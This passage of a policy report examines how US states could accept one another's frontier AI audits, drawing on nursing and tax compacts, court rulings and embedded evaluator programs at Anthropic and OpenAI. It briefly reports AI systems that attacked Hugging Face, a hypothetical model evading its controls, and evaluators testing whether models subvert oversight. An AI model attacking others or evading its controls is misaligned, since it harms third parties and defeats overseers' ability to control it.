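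That clearance rate supports the complaint lawyers made in 2023 that states were treating honest graduates of the schools like people who had bought transcripts. New York also expected that some of its 903 nurses had really trained. The Department of Veterans Affairs removed 89 nurses from patient care and found no case of patient harm, though harm from a missed symptom is hard to trace to a diploma.

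Federal prosecutors had convicted 30 people by the time they announced a second phase in September 2025. They charged 12 more defendants over another group of Florida schools, which they say produced about 7,300 false diplomas.

### Do multistate nurses get into more trouble?

NCSBN researchers Zhong, Martin and Alexander compared discipline rates for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, in *A Comparison of Discipline Between Nurses Holding a Multi- or Single-State License* (2022). They used Nursys records on more than 4.8 million licensed nurses. Boards disciplined 0.11% of nurses with multistate licenses, 0.23% of nurses in states outside the compact, and 0.40% of nurses in compact states who held only a single-state license.

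The gap between the first and last figures is weak evidence of the compact's effect, because the uniform requirements affect which nurses are in each group. A nurse with a felony conviction or in a monitoring program for addiction cannot get a new multistate license and ends up in the single-state group. The researchers note that boards later discipline such nurses more often.

They argue that low-risk groups do not explain the result, since multistate nurses had lower rates at every age and for both sexes. But their tables divide the number of disciplined nurses in each group by *all* nurses with that type of license. For example, the 0.09% for women is the 1,276 disciplined women divided by all 1,468,682 multistate nurses, men included. Because these are not rates within each sex or age group, they cannot rule out a difference in who holds which license.

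A better comparison includes all nurses, regardless of license type. Boards disciplined 0.24% of nurses in compact states and 0.23% in other states, which is nearly the same rate. This is decent evidence that joining the compact does not cause a large rise in misconduct. It is weaker evidence about patient safety, because a board that never investigates also has a low discipline rate.

Only 155 multistate nurses got into trouble for conduct in a member state other than their own. NCSBN could not say how many nurses had worked across state lines that year, so the rate is unknown. NCSBN, which wrote the study, also has an interest in the compact because it created and promotes it.

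### Why California, New York and Illinois are still outside

The compact's 43 members in September 2025 were 41 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, but not all had put it into practice. Connecticut did so on October 1, 2025, according to NCSBN. Massachusetts enacted the compact in November 2024 but was not yet operating it in 2026, according to *Nurse Licensure Compact States in 2026*, a guide from the staffing company DirectShifts. The guide lists California, New York, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Oregon, Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii among the states that still have not joined.

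All three states with frontier AI laws are thus outside the best-developed licensing compact. An August 2025 chart in the commission's report covers compacts for professions from medicine to cosmetology. California and New York were the only states that had joined none of them, and Illinois had joined two.

A state can stay out of the compact without being hostile to nurses from elsewhere. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, put the compact in her budget proposal again in 2025, but the legislature left it out. In Illinois, a new sponsor introduced a bill that added requirements on continuing education and demographic data for visiting nurses. California was the only state outside the compact with no bill to join that year. One explanation, reported by Advisory Board (2018), is that California rarely has trouble recruiting nurses because its hospitals pay well and have favorable nurse-to-patient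 ratios.

Nurses' organizations have made the fullest case against joining. The Ohio Nurses Association argued in 2017 that the state would lose control over who practiced there and lose license fees while paying for membership, and that power would move from nurses' associations to the commission. In 2020 the Washington State Nurses Association argued in *Nurse Licensure Compact* that the state could not track visiting nurses, that the fee for a home-state license might rise to more than $200, and that traveling nurses had kept working in the pandemic while the association's own members lost shifts. The Michigan Nurses Association and the union National Nurses United oppose Michigan's bill, which passed the state House in 2025.

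Ohio, Washington, Alabama and Kansas have all joined since then. Alabama's board had warned about shared mistakes. Kansas's attorney general wrote in 1999 that the state could not legally join because it might have to admit nurses trained through a correspondence course in aromatherapy. The common education requirement addresses Kansas's objection, and the felony rule addresses much of Ohio's.

The worry about weaker standards in other states would matter a great deal for AI audits. Objections about jobs and fees would matter little, since a visiting auditor is unlikely to take a shift from a union member. California may be more open to sharing records than to sharing authority. By 2019 it was taking part in Nursys's notification service, though it had stayed out of the database a decade earlier and still had not joined the compact.

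### What would carry over to AI audits

A nursing license certifies a person's competence, which usually changes slowly, so Texas can rely on a Tennessee license for years. An AI audit covers what a company did with particular models over a set period, so it goes out of date much faster. States that accepted a common audit would need to base their acceptance on which models it covers as well as how old it is.

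The compact's rule on moving could serve as a model for handling changes between audits. A nurse who moves to another member state has 60 days to apply for a license there. Accepting states could likewise require a developer to send each of them a short supplement from its auditor within 60 days of releasing a new frontier model or substantially rewriting its framework.

Withdrawing a privilege locally would work much less well for frontier AI. When North Carolina bars a nurse, its patients are safe from that nurse. If New York rejected an audit of a model that people in other states continued to use, New Yorkers would still face much of the danger, because a cyberattack or biological weapon could reach them from another state. New York also has no license or privilege to withdraw, only penalties and the ownership filing, so rejecting an audit would mainly be a way to ask for better evidence.

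The duty to report open investigations would be worth copying. The Illinois act requires a developer to publish a redacted report, but other states might not hear that the Attorney General doubted the report. If a preliminary inquiry found the doubt reasonable, a confidential notice to every accepting state would give them time to hold off on relying on the report. Developers might object that an unproven suspicion could spread to many states, as it did for the honest graduates in Maryland. Limiting the notice to officials would reduce that harm but not eliminate it.

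California's plan to designate independent verification organizations closely resembles Florida's approval of nursing schools. If Illinois or a later state accepted reports from any auditor on California's list, it would depend on California to notice a dishonest auditor. Auditors should therefore have to list each signed report in a database that all accepting states can search. If California suspended an auditor, the other states would know within a day which reports to recheck, and like Maryland they might find that most of them are sound.

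A nursing diploma records how someone trained, and the NCLEX measures what they can do. People who bought diplomas and passed the exam had only the second kind of evidence. The Illinois audit is more like the diploma, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedures and need not test the model. A state that wanted both kinds of evidence would have to request model tests separately, before the auditor began.

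A commission with binding rules could settle questions that are likely to divide auditors, such as how large a lapse counts as a material deviation, without returning to the legislatures each time, which would be valuable in a field that changes every few months. But the nursing boards needed 32 months to bring a revised compact into force, even though they already had 25 members, an association to run the database and a test that everyone used. Amending it now takes a vote in every member's legislature. The state AI offices could start sooner with a shared database and an agreement to report doubts about auditors. Both need far less new law and involve a kind of cooperation that California and New York have already accepted elsewhere.

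## What obliges a state to accept another state's result

A shared database would show every state that an auditor had reviewed a developer, but no state would have to accept the audit. Money transmitter regulators accept one another's examinations because it saves them work, and any of them could stop. Nursing boards in the Nurse Licensure Compact must admit nurses from other member states because their legislatures enacted that requirement. A developer that wants to avoid a second audit needs states to have a similar legal duty. Otherwise a state could accept its audit one year and seek a penalty the next.

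States have five main ways to commit themselves, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Instrument | What it obliges a state to do | To create it | To leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal practice | Nothing | Nothing | Stop |
| Memorandum of understanding between agencies | Little more than try | Agency heads sign | Short notice, such as 90 days |
| Acceptance clause in a statute | The agency must count any audit that qualifies | One legislature votes | The same legislature votes again |
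| Compact without Congress's consent | Follow the text, though two state courts have allowed less than members might expect | Every member enacts the same text | Repeal, after any notice the text requires |
| Compact with Congress's consent | Follow the text, which overrides conflicting state law | The same, plus an act of Congress | Whatever the text allows |

For AI audits, the most important step is moving from an agreement between agencies to a clause in a statute, because an agency can promise to rely on another state's work only if its legislature has left it that choice. Georgia's banking department, for instance, may examine money transmitters as often as it thinks necessary, so it can decide that another state's examination is enough. Illinois's emergency management agency lacks this freedom because the state's frontier AI act requires a yearly audit. The Illinois Attorney General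 has a little more room, since only that office can sue for the penalty, and it could decline to sue a developer that had only another state's audit. The developer would still be violating the act, however, and the next Attorney General could decide to sue.

### When Congress must consent

Under the Constitution's Compact Clause, no state may "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Read literally, this would cover even an agreement to share examination reports. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), limiting the clause to agreements that increase the states' political power in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy. The Court gave examples of agreements that could not concern the federal government, such as one state shipping goods over another's canal, or two states draining a malarial district on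 their border.

The leading modern case involved audits. In the 1960s, Congress was considering limits on how states could tax companies that operated nationally. State tax administrators responded with the Multistate Tax Compact, which created a commission to make state tax systems more uniform and to audit companies for any member that asked. They presented a draft in January 1967, and the compact took effect that August, once seven states had enacted it. The revised nursing compact took more than four times as long. The tax compact's unusual speed was probably due mainly to the threat of federal legislation.

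In 1972 U.S. Steel and three other companies sued on behalf of every company facing one of the commission's audits, arguing that the compact was void because Congress had never approved it. Seven justices upheld it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). They reasoned that the members gained no power they lacked individually, since each state could already audit these companies, could reject the commission's regulations, and could leave at any time. The justices conceded that states acting together might have more bargaining power over companies, but held that the test was whether states gained power at the expense of the federal government. Justice Byron White replied in his dissent that the Compact Clause protects very little if it does not cover a scheme of "such complexity and detail".

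A compact under which states accepted each other's AI audits would probably pass the 1978 test, since any state can already require an audit or decide which audits satisfy its law. The outcome would be less certain if the compact's commission could set safety limits for models, because the federal government could argue that such limits interfered with national security. Congressional consent would remove the doubt, but Congress might not give it. Between 1966 and 1973, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to approve the tax compact, and none passed.

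### How firmly a compact holds its members

A state can enact a compact and later pass an ordinary statute that contradicts it. California did this with the tax compact, which it had joined in 1974. The compact let a company calculate the share of its income that a state could tax using either the state's own formula or the compact's, which averaged the shares of the company's property, payroll and sales in the state. In 1993 California required companies to use a formula that counted sales twice. For a company with 10% of its property, 10% of its payroll and 40% of its sales in California, the compact's formula assigns 20% of its income to the state, and the 1993 formula assigns 25%.

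In *Gillette Co. v. Franchise Tax Bd* (2015), six companies sued for refunds of about $34 million and lost in the California Supreme Court, which found that the tax compact was not a binding contract between its members. The court considered whether the members owed each other anything, whether a member could act alone, and whether the joint commission had real regulatory power. It found that the choice of formula benefited taxpayers and was not a promise to other states, that any state could leave without notice, and that the commission's regulations were advisory. Only seven of the 16 members still used the compact's formula, and the commission told the court that the compact did not bind its members. The court expressly did not decide whether a binding compact would override other state law without Congress's approval.

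States that wanted a firmer AI compact could therefore make acceptance a duty that members owe each other, require notice before a member leaves, and give a commission real authority. But a Colorado case shows that courts might not let a commission use all of that authority.

Colorado belongs to a compact whose commission approves life insurance policies for sale in all member states. One of the commission's standards let an insurer refuse to pay if the policyholder died by suicide within two years, but a Colorado statute allowed this only in the first year. A man who bought a $500,000 policy in January 2014 died by suicide in March 2015, after the statute's period had ended but within the commission's. The insurer, Amica, refused to pay the beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

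In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled for Wertz, holding that a legislature may let an agency fill in details, or determine a fact on which a law depends, but may not let it override a statute. Amica pointed out that the compact allowed Colorado to opt out of any standard. The court answered that opting out would apply only to the future and could not fix an improper delegation of power. If Congress approves a compact, the compact becomes federal law, so its rules can override state statutes, but Congress had not approved this one.

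The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission, which runs the compact, had argued in the trial court that a compact is both a statute and a contract, and that this combination lets states achieve enforceable uniformity. The argument has practical force, since a common standard is worth much less if each state's older statutes can override it. Squire Patton Boggs' *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020) called the ruling a "stunning setback for state insurance regulation". The commission hired the same law firm that year to review its governance, including the effects of the ruling (Squire Patton Boggs, 2021). The ruling is narrow and binds only Colorado courts. California and New York were not members of the insurance compact in October 2018, according to Miller's *Federal Court Upholds Policy Approved Under the Interstate Insurance Compact* (2018).

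The same conflict could arise over AI audits. If a compact commission decided that one audit every two years was enough, but a member state's statute required one every year, the developer would still need the yearly audit in that state under the reasoning in *Wertz*. The nursing commission's rules could face a similar challenge wherever they contradict a member state's statute, unless Congress has approved the compact.

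Leaving a compact can also be harder than joining it. In 1953, with Congress's approval, New York and New Jersey created a commission to fight organized crime at their shared port. The compact did not mention withdrawal. By 2018 more than 80% of the port's work was on the New Jersey side, and New Jersey enacted a law to leave. The commission sued, and later New York did too. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let New Jersey leave. It applied the ordinary contract rule that either party may end a contract that requires continuing performance for an indefinite time. The rule does not apply to compacts that set boundaries or divide water rights, and states can write a different rule into a compact. The Delaware River Basin Compact, for example, does not allow one state to end it alone for the first 100 years.

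A compact on AI audits would fall under the same default rule, because it would require states to keep accepting reports. Its drafters should still include a withdrawal clause. Requiring a year's notice would let a developer finish an audit it had begun when it expected several states to accept the result.

### One tax audit for many states

The Multistate Tax Commission's joint audit program is the closest working example of one audit for many states. It is more like an examination than an audit, because the auditors work for the states and can ask a court to enforce a request for records. Multistate Tax Commission (2019) describes subpoenas as a last resort.

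In the Multistate Tax Commission's joint audit program, the participating states choose which companies to audit. Each state can nominate companies, and a 2013 draft of the commission's *Income Tax Nominations Forms* allowed two per state and required reasons. The states then vote, and under the *Charter for the MTC Joint Audit Program and Audit Committee* (2024), every participating state has one vote on the committee that oversees the program. A company can also ask for a joint audit. According to the commission's *Taxpayer-Initiated Joint Audits* page, companies with tax obligations in at least ten participating states get preference, and the committee considers whether at least seven are willing to take part.

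The Multistate Tax Commission's *Audit Program* page describes the rest of the process. Once the states have picked a company, each state that wants to join the audit signs an authorization. A commission auditor visits the company, reviews its records and discusses proposed adjustments with it. The commission then sends each participating state a separate recommended finding. Even in this program, no state has to accept its finding. Each can change it before sending the company its own bill, which the company can contest.

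The separate findings are the most useful part of the design for AI. The commission's auditor collects records once, and the commission applies each state's own tax rules to them. An AI auditor could similarly examine a developer's files once, then write one finding under the Illinois act and another under New York's stricter wording about frameworks, so the states would share evidence without sharing legal conclusions. Choosing whom to audit would be simpler than in the tax program, because Illinois requires an audit of every large frontier developer every year.

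The states cover the tax program's costs through audit fees, and the commission's executive committee approves the schedule that divides them (Hegar, *Proposed FY 2026 Budget*, 2025). The Multistate Tax Commission's *Treasurers Report 3Q 2026* (2026) lists the program's budgeted revenue for the year as about $5.8 million. A state can easily reduce its participation. Rhode Island dropped the sales tax audits and kept the rest, and its fee fell accordingly (Multistate Tax Commission, *Budget Cover Memo FY2026*, 2025).

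*Mississippi Joins MTC Corp. Income Tax Audit Program* (Williams, 2024) reported that Mississippi became the 30th state in the program in July 2024. The tax compact had only 16 members in 2015, so a state can apparently buy the audits without joining the compact. That would help an AI program recruit the three states with frontier laws. Illinois left the tax compact in 1975, California repealed it in 2012, and New York had not joined by 1978.

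The program's results vary greatly from year to year. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Audit Director’s Report FY 2023 Annual Report* (2023) put the income tax that auditors proposed to collect at $170.8 million. The figure was $297.7 million in the 2024 edition and $324.4 million in the 2025 edition. In fiscal 2026 it fell to $80.6 million, plus $3.2 million in sales tax, according to the commission's *Report of the Audit Committee and Audit Program* (2026). Proposed assessments that year were still more than 14 times the program's budgeted revenue. But states may change these proposals and companies may dispute them, and the commission does not report how much the states eventually collected.

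The number of audits is small for a program with about 30 members. In fiscal 2026, staff finished five income tax audits, parts of four others, and parts of eight sales tax audits. Another 35 audits across the two taxes were still in progress. Three auditors left during the year. Bloomberg Tax's *Multistate Tax Group Rejects Real-Time Sales Tax Audit Scheme* (2024) reports that in November 2024 the audit committee shelved a proposal to let large retailers volunteer for "real-time" sales tax audits, partly because the commission lacked the resources.

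Companies have also complained about secrecy. The committee meets in closed session to choose which companies to audit because the discussion involves confidential tax information, according to National Law Review's *A Very Scary Time of the Year* (2014). When a taxpayer's representative asked which state had nominated the company and why, the committee asked its lawyers for a policy against answering, according to Multistate Tax Commission (2022). It adopted the policy in November 2021. The commission's own *Audit Nomination Process High Level Outline* (2013) noted that some states did not seem to put much thought into nominations. Still, Borens (2024), in *Managing the growing MTC Audit Program*, repeated her firm's earlier judgment that the program was gaining in prominence and arguably effectiveness. The firm advises the companies under audit, so its judgment is decent evidence.

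### What the frontier AI laws provide

None of the three frontier laws requires a state to accept another state's audit. The Illinois law has an "Interoperability" section that lets a developer comply by meeting equivalent federal requirements that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The section covers only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, so passing an audit under a future New York mandate would not count toward compliance in Illinois.

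California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), comes closer. Section 8898.1(g) tells the Government Operations Agency to align its procedures and criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. Subsection (h) tells it to minimize duplicate obligations, including by allowing the reuse of audits "prepared to satisfy substantially similar requirements". This would be an acceptance clause if it applied to developers' duties, but the enacted text limits the reuse to "purposes of this section", and Section 8898.1 is about how auditors apply for designation and how the agency judges them. An auditor could perhaps submit its Illinois work to support an application, but developers would not benefit because they have no audit duty in California.

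Subsection (g) may matter more in the long run. If California aligned its criteria with the standards Illinois auditors use, a later legislature could accept Illinois reports without asking auditors to change their methods. But the phrase "to the extent practicable" lets the agency do very little.

### What a full acceptance clause would contain

A state that copied the Illinois audit requirement could add a clause along these lines:

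1. A developer satisfies this state's yearly audit requirement by filing an audit report made under the law of any state on the agency's list.
2. The agency lists another state's law if it finds that the law requires an audit of substantially the same duties by a competent and independent auditor. It checks the list every year and whenever a listed state amends its law.
3. The report must name the frontier models it covers and the period it covers, which must have ended within the past 12 months. If the developer has since released a new frontier model, the auditor adds a supplement.
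4. If this state's law requires something that the other state's law does not, the auditor covers it in a separate finding based on the same evidence.
5. The agency has 60 days to refuse a report in writing, giving a specific reason, such as a missing model or a conflict of interest. If it does not respond, the report counts. It sends any refusal to the other states that accept the same report.
6. Acceptance satisfies only the duty to obtain an audit. The state can still penalize the developer for breaking its framework or making false statements.
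7. If the report proves materially false or incomplete, acceptance ends and the developer has 90 days to obtain a new audit.

The second provision is there because of *Wertz*. If a legislature accepted any audit that satisfied Illinois law "as amended from time to time", Illinois legislators could in effect rewrite the accepting state's audit requirement, and a court might object. An agency that decides whether two laws are equivalent is determining a fact, which the Colorado justices allow. Courts in other states may rule differently.

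The 60-day limit in the fifth provision favors developers by preventing the ambiguous silence common in the money transmitter program. However, an understaffed agency could accept a poor audit by missing the deadline. A longer deadline would reduce this risk but keep developers waiting longer.

Some legislators will want to accept audits only from states that accept theirs. This condition would give them leverage, but Illinois currently accepts no other state's audit, so a second state with the condition could not accept Illinois reports. Without the condition, the second state could accept them as soon as its law took effect.

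The strongest objection to any such clause is that a developer could choose to be audited under the easiest listed law. The agency could remove a weak law from its list, though officials may hesitate to declare another state's law inadequate. Requiring the audit to follow the law of the state where the developer has its headquarters would prevent this, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which requires no audit.

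## Who audits, and what they and the states may see

How far a state could trust another state's audit depends on who wrote the report and how much of the evidence officials can check. Financial regulators can check a good deal because government employees examine the company and keep the evidence. Other states will be able to check much less of an Illinois audit, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, receives the report first, and decides what to black out before Illinois sees it.

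### Two chains of evidence

The members of a joint team examining a money transmitter or mortgage company work for the states. A company that refuses to give them records, as Bayview did, puts its licenses at risk. The examiners keep the working papers, and other states that have signed the cooperative agreement can ask for the full report. The public normally sees neither the working papers nor the report.

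The Illinois General Assembly gave the evidence from an AI audit a different route:

1. The developer hires an auditor and gives it "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.
2. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read the materials on its premises. It may also restrict taking notes, making copies, and keeping or removing documents.
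3. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.
4. The developer redacts the report, publishes it, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in their copy. No provision gives officials a right to unredacted audit reports or auditors' working papers, though the act exempts both from public records requests if either office obtains them. Legislators apparently expected that officials might get them another way, perhaps in a lawsuit or because a developer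 volunteered them.

Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that a developer skipped a biological weapons test that its framework promised, and explains why the omission was material. The developer reasonably blacks out the name of the test and the explanation, because publishing them could help someone build a weapon. A New York official who reads the published copy learns only that the developer deviated from its testing plan, and cannot tell whether the deviation was a paperwork lapse or a dangerous gap. Asking Illinois may not help, because it has the same redacted copy. The auditor may have promised the developer confidentiality, and the Illinois act does not require the developer to answer New York's questions. Other states will see less of an AI audit than they see of a mortgage examination, although the public will see more.

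Illinois officials also lack clear authority to share what they learn privately. The act lets them send reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means Illinois's own, but it has no similar clause for audits. Anyone can download the redacted audit report, but the officials' doubts about it and the developer's answers to their questions would be more useful to other states. If Illinois sent these to Colorado, for example, Colorado's public records law would govern the copy, and the Illinois exemption would not protect it there.

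Mortgage regulators share examination reports under written agreements, and in the Bayview order they insisted that a company may show them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege. The Illinois act does not mention privilege. Cooley warns developers that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. If a model evaded its controls, a developer following that advice could have its lawyers run the internal inquiry and then refuse to show the auditor the result. It is unclear whether the auditor's right to necessary materials would override the privilege.

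Illinois and California rules on keeping documents could also conflict when one auditor works under both. From 2029, an auditor who checks compliance with California law must keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years, according to the text of AB 1405 from CalMatters. An Illinois developer may forbid its auditor to keep any documents. A firm that did both audits in one visit would therefore need the developer's permission to keep the documents California requires.

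States could solve most of these problems without forcing developers to hand over sensitive files. Each accepting state could require a developer to let state officials read the unredacted report on the developer's premises. Illinois already lets developers impose this condition on auditors, so a developer could hardly argue that it is unsafe. The auditor could also leave a numbered list of every record it relied on, and the developer would have to preserve those records so that a second auditor or a state official could examine the same evidence years later.

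### Who may be an auditor

Illinois senator John Curran was criticizing an early version of the bill when he complained that his next-door neighbor could serve as an auditor. Later amendments clarified who may audit and added the rules for protecting proprietary information. CNHI reported that the amendments came from recommendations and requests by the emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, which will have to hire an auditor. It is unclear who asked for which change.

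The enacted text requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This excludes most laypeople, but a consultant who once hired a former safety researcher for a short project might qualify, because the act sets no minimum amount of experience and no official approves auditors in advance. The Attorney General could later sue the developer for failing to obtain the required audit, but by then the year's audit would be over and other states might have accepted it.

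California has two laws on auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will judge the competence of independent verification organizations (IVOs), while AB 1405 lets almost any auditor register but sets rules of conduct.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges competence | The developer, when it hires | The Government Operations Agency, on application | Nobody at registration, though each audit team must have the necessary skills |
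| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Must not affect the IVO's judgment | No interest likely to impair independence |
| Fee | May not depend on the result | Market rate, and may not depend on the result | Reasonable compensation |
| Employment ties | Auditor discloses conflicts in its report | IVO may not depend on the developer's operations or management | No job talks during the audit, and no staff who worked on its subject for the developer in the past 12 months |
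| Auditing one's own work | Not addressed | Not addressed directly | Forbidden |
| Sanction on the auditor | None | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

The Illinois rules are strict about auditors' financial ties to developers but lax about job offers from them. An auditor's lead partner could negotiate a job at the developer while writing the report, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. AB 1405 forbids this, but the enacted law bars auditors from taking a job with the developer only during the audit. An earlier version barred it for 12 months afterward. Hopes of a job did not explain why state bank examiners were lenient, but those examiners worked for governments, and AI auditors with rare skills may get more tempting offers.

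Other states should not treat a California registration number as proof of competence. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and the procedures and standards it uses. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Designation under SB 813 would be better evidence, since the agency must consider the applicant's technical staff and methods, and the IVO must report every year on changes to its funding that bear on its independence. The enacted text, as reproduced by the bill tracker GovBuddy, leaves the detailed criteria to the agency, so it is not yet clear how demanding they will be.

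Under AB 1405, a licensed accountant or accounting firm satisfies the rules on independence and report contents by following the accounting profession's standards. If it breaks the law, the agency refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which can investigate under its existing powers. An accounting firm could therefore lose its professional license, a risk that a new AI auditing firm does not face.

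None of these rules changes who chooses the auditor. Illinois could change that fairly easily because its emergency management agency already charges large frontier developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could have the agency hire the auditor with money from the same charge, so that an auditor who wanted more work would need to satisfy the state instead of the developer. The agency would then have to judge auditors' competence itself, and California's list of IVOs could help.

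### The auditors available in 2026

No firm has yet carried out the Illinois audit. The people with the most relevant experience are outside researchers, usually called embedded evaluators or assessors, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have let into their offices. Their agreements show what access a developer will grant voluntarily, and in some ways give the researchers better terms than an Illinois auditor will have by law.

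Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had begun working with "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

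In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that its findings depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The Illinois act gives an auditor no right to add such a note after the developer has redacted the report.

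METR also compared the published and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the published version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

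This comparison is good evidence that unredacted access matters. A state official with only the public report would have read a more confident answer than Anthropic gave internally. An Illinois auditor could make the same comparison, because the act entitles it to unredacted versions of published documents, and the result would be relevant to the ban on materially misleading statements. But the developer could then redact the auditor's explanation of the difference.

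OpenAI's terms are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results), and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring too. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for problems such as deception.

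Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms in some detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois auditor from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Developer's choice, every year |
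| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, evaluations and transcripts | Materials "reasonably necessary" |
| Redactions | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models | Developer redacts on the grounds listed in the act |
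| Can disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No right in the act |

Transluce expects to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report will cover only released models. It will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will see them. State officials could have the same right to a complete copy, and the Illinois act already requires them to restrict access to reports on the internal use of models.

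Access to staff has drawn the most criticism. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find what they have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

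Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems fair, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

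Illinois legislators left the same gap. They gave the auditor a right to materials but no explicit right to interview anyone, and an auditor can hardly judge whether staff follow a safety procedure without asking them. The act's whistleblower section protects certain safety staff who take concerns to state or federal authorities, to a superior or to a colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not list the auditor, so an employee might reasonably stay quiet. A second state could add a right to private interviews and protection for the people interviewed in its own audit law, and developers would probably follow the stronger rule in a shared audit.

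Developers also want time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. The Illinois act requires the developer to publish within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but it does not limit how long the auditor and the developer may discuss a draft beforehand.

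### Evaluators and auditors

Embedded assessors mostly investigate how models behave and how well developers' tests and monitors work. The Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework over a year, which calls for different skills. Accounting firms know how to sample records and trace a decision through an organization, while researchers at METR or Apollo can recognize a misleading test result. Illinois lets auditors contract with technical experts, and a team with both sets of skills would probably do the best work. Anthropic already uses Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator alongside SecureBio and METR.

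Technical experts matter partly because an auditor could easily look at the wrong stage of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so an auditor who read only the final test results would miss it too. Since a framework must cover risk from internal use, the auditor has a good argument that pre-release records are "reasonably necessary".

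Goodfire, OpenAI's fourth assessor, shows why a rule against auditing one's own work matters. Its staff will help monitor and debug training runs, and they write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Nothing suggests that Goodfire has behaved badly, but if it later audited a training process it had helped debug, it could be judging its own work. AB 1405 would forbid such an audit if Goodfire had materially developed or operated the process, while the Illinois act would forbid it only if one company had a financial interest in the other.

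The voluntary agreements could still improve the compulsory audits. Illinois auditors must follow "best practices", and Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If auditors widely adopted such a standard by 2028, the Attorney General could argue that an audit without similar disclosures did not satisfy the act. This route would be slow and uncertain, whereas a state agency could simply require the disclosures.

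### When a few firms audit everyone

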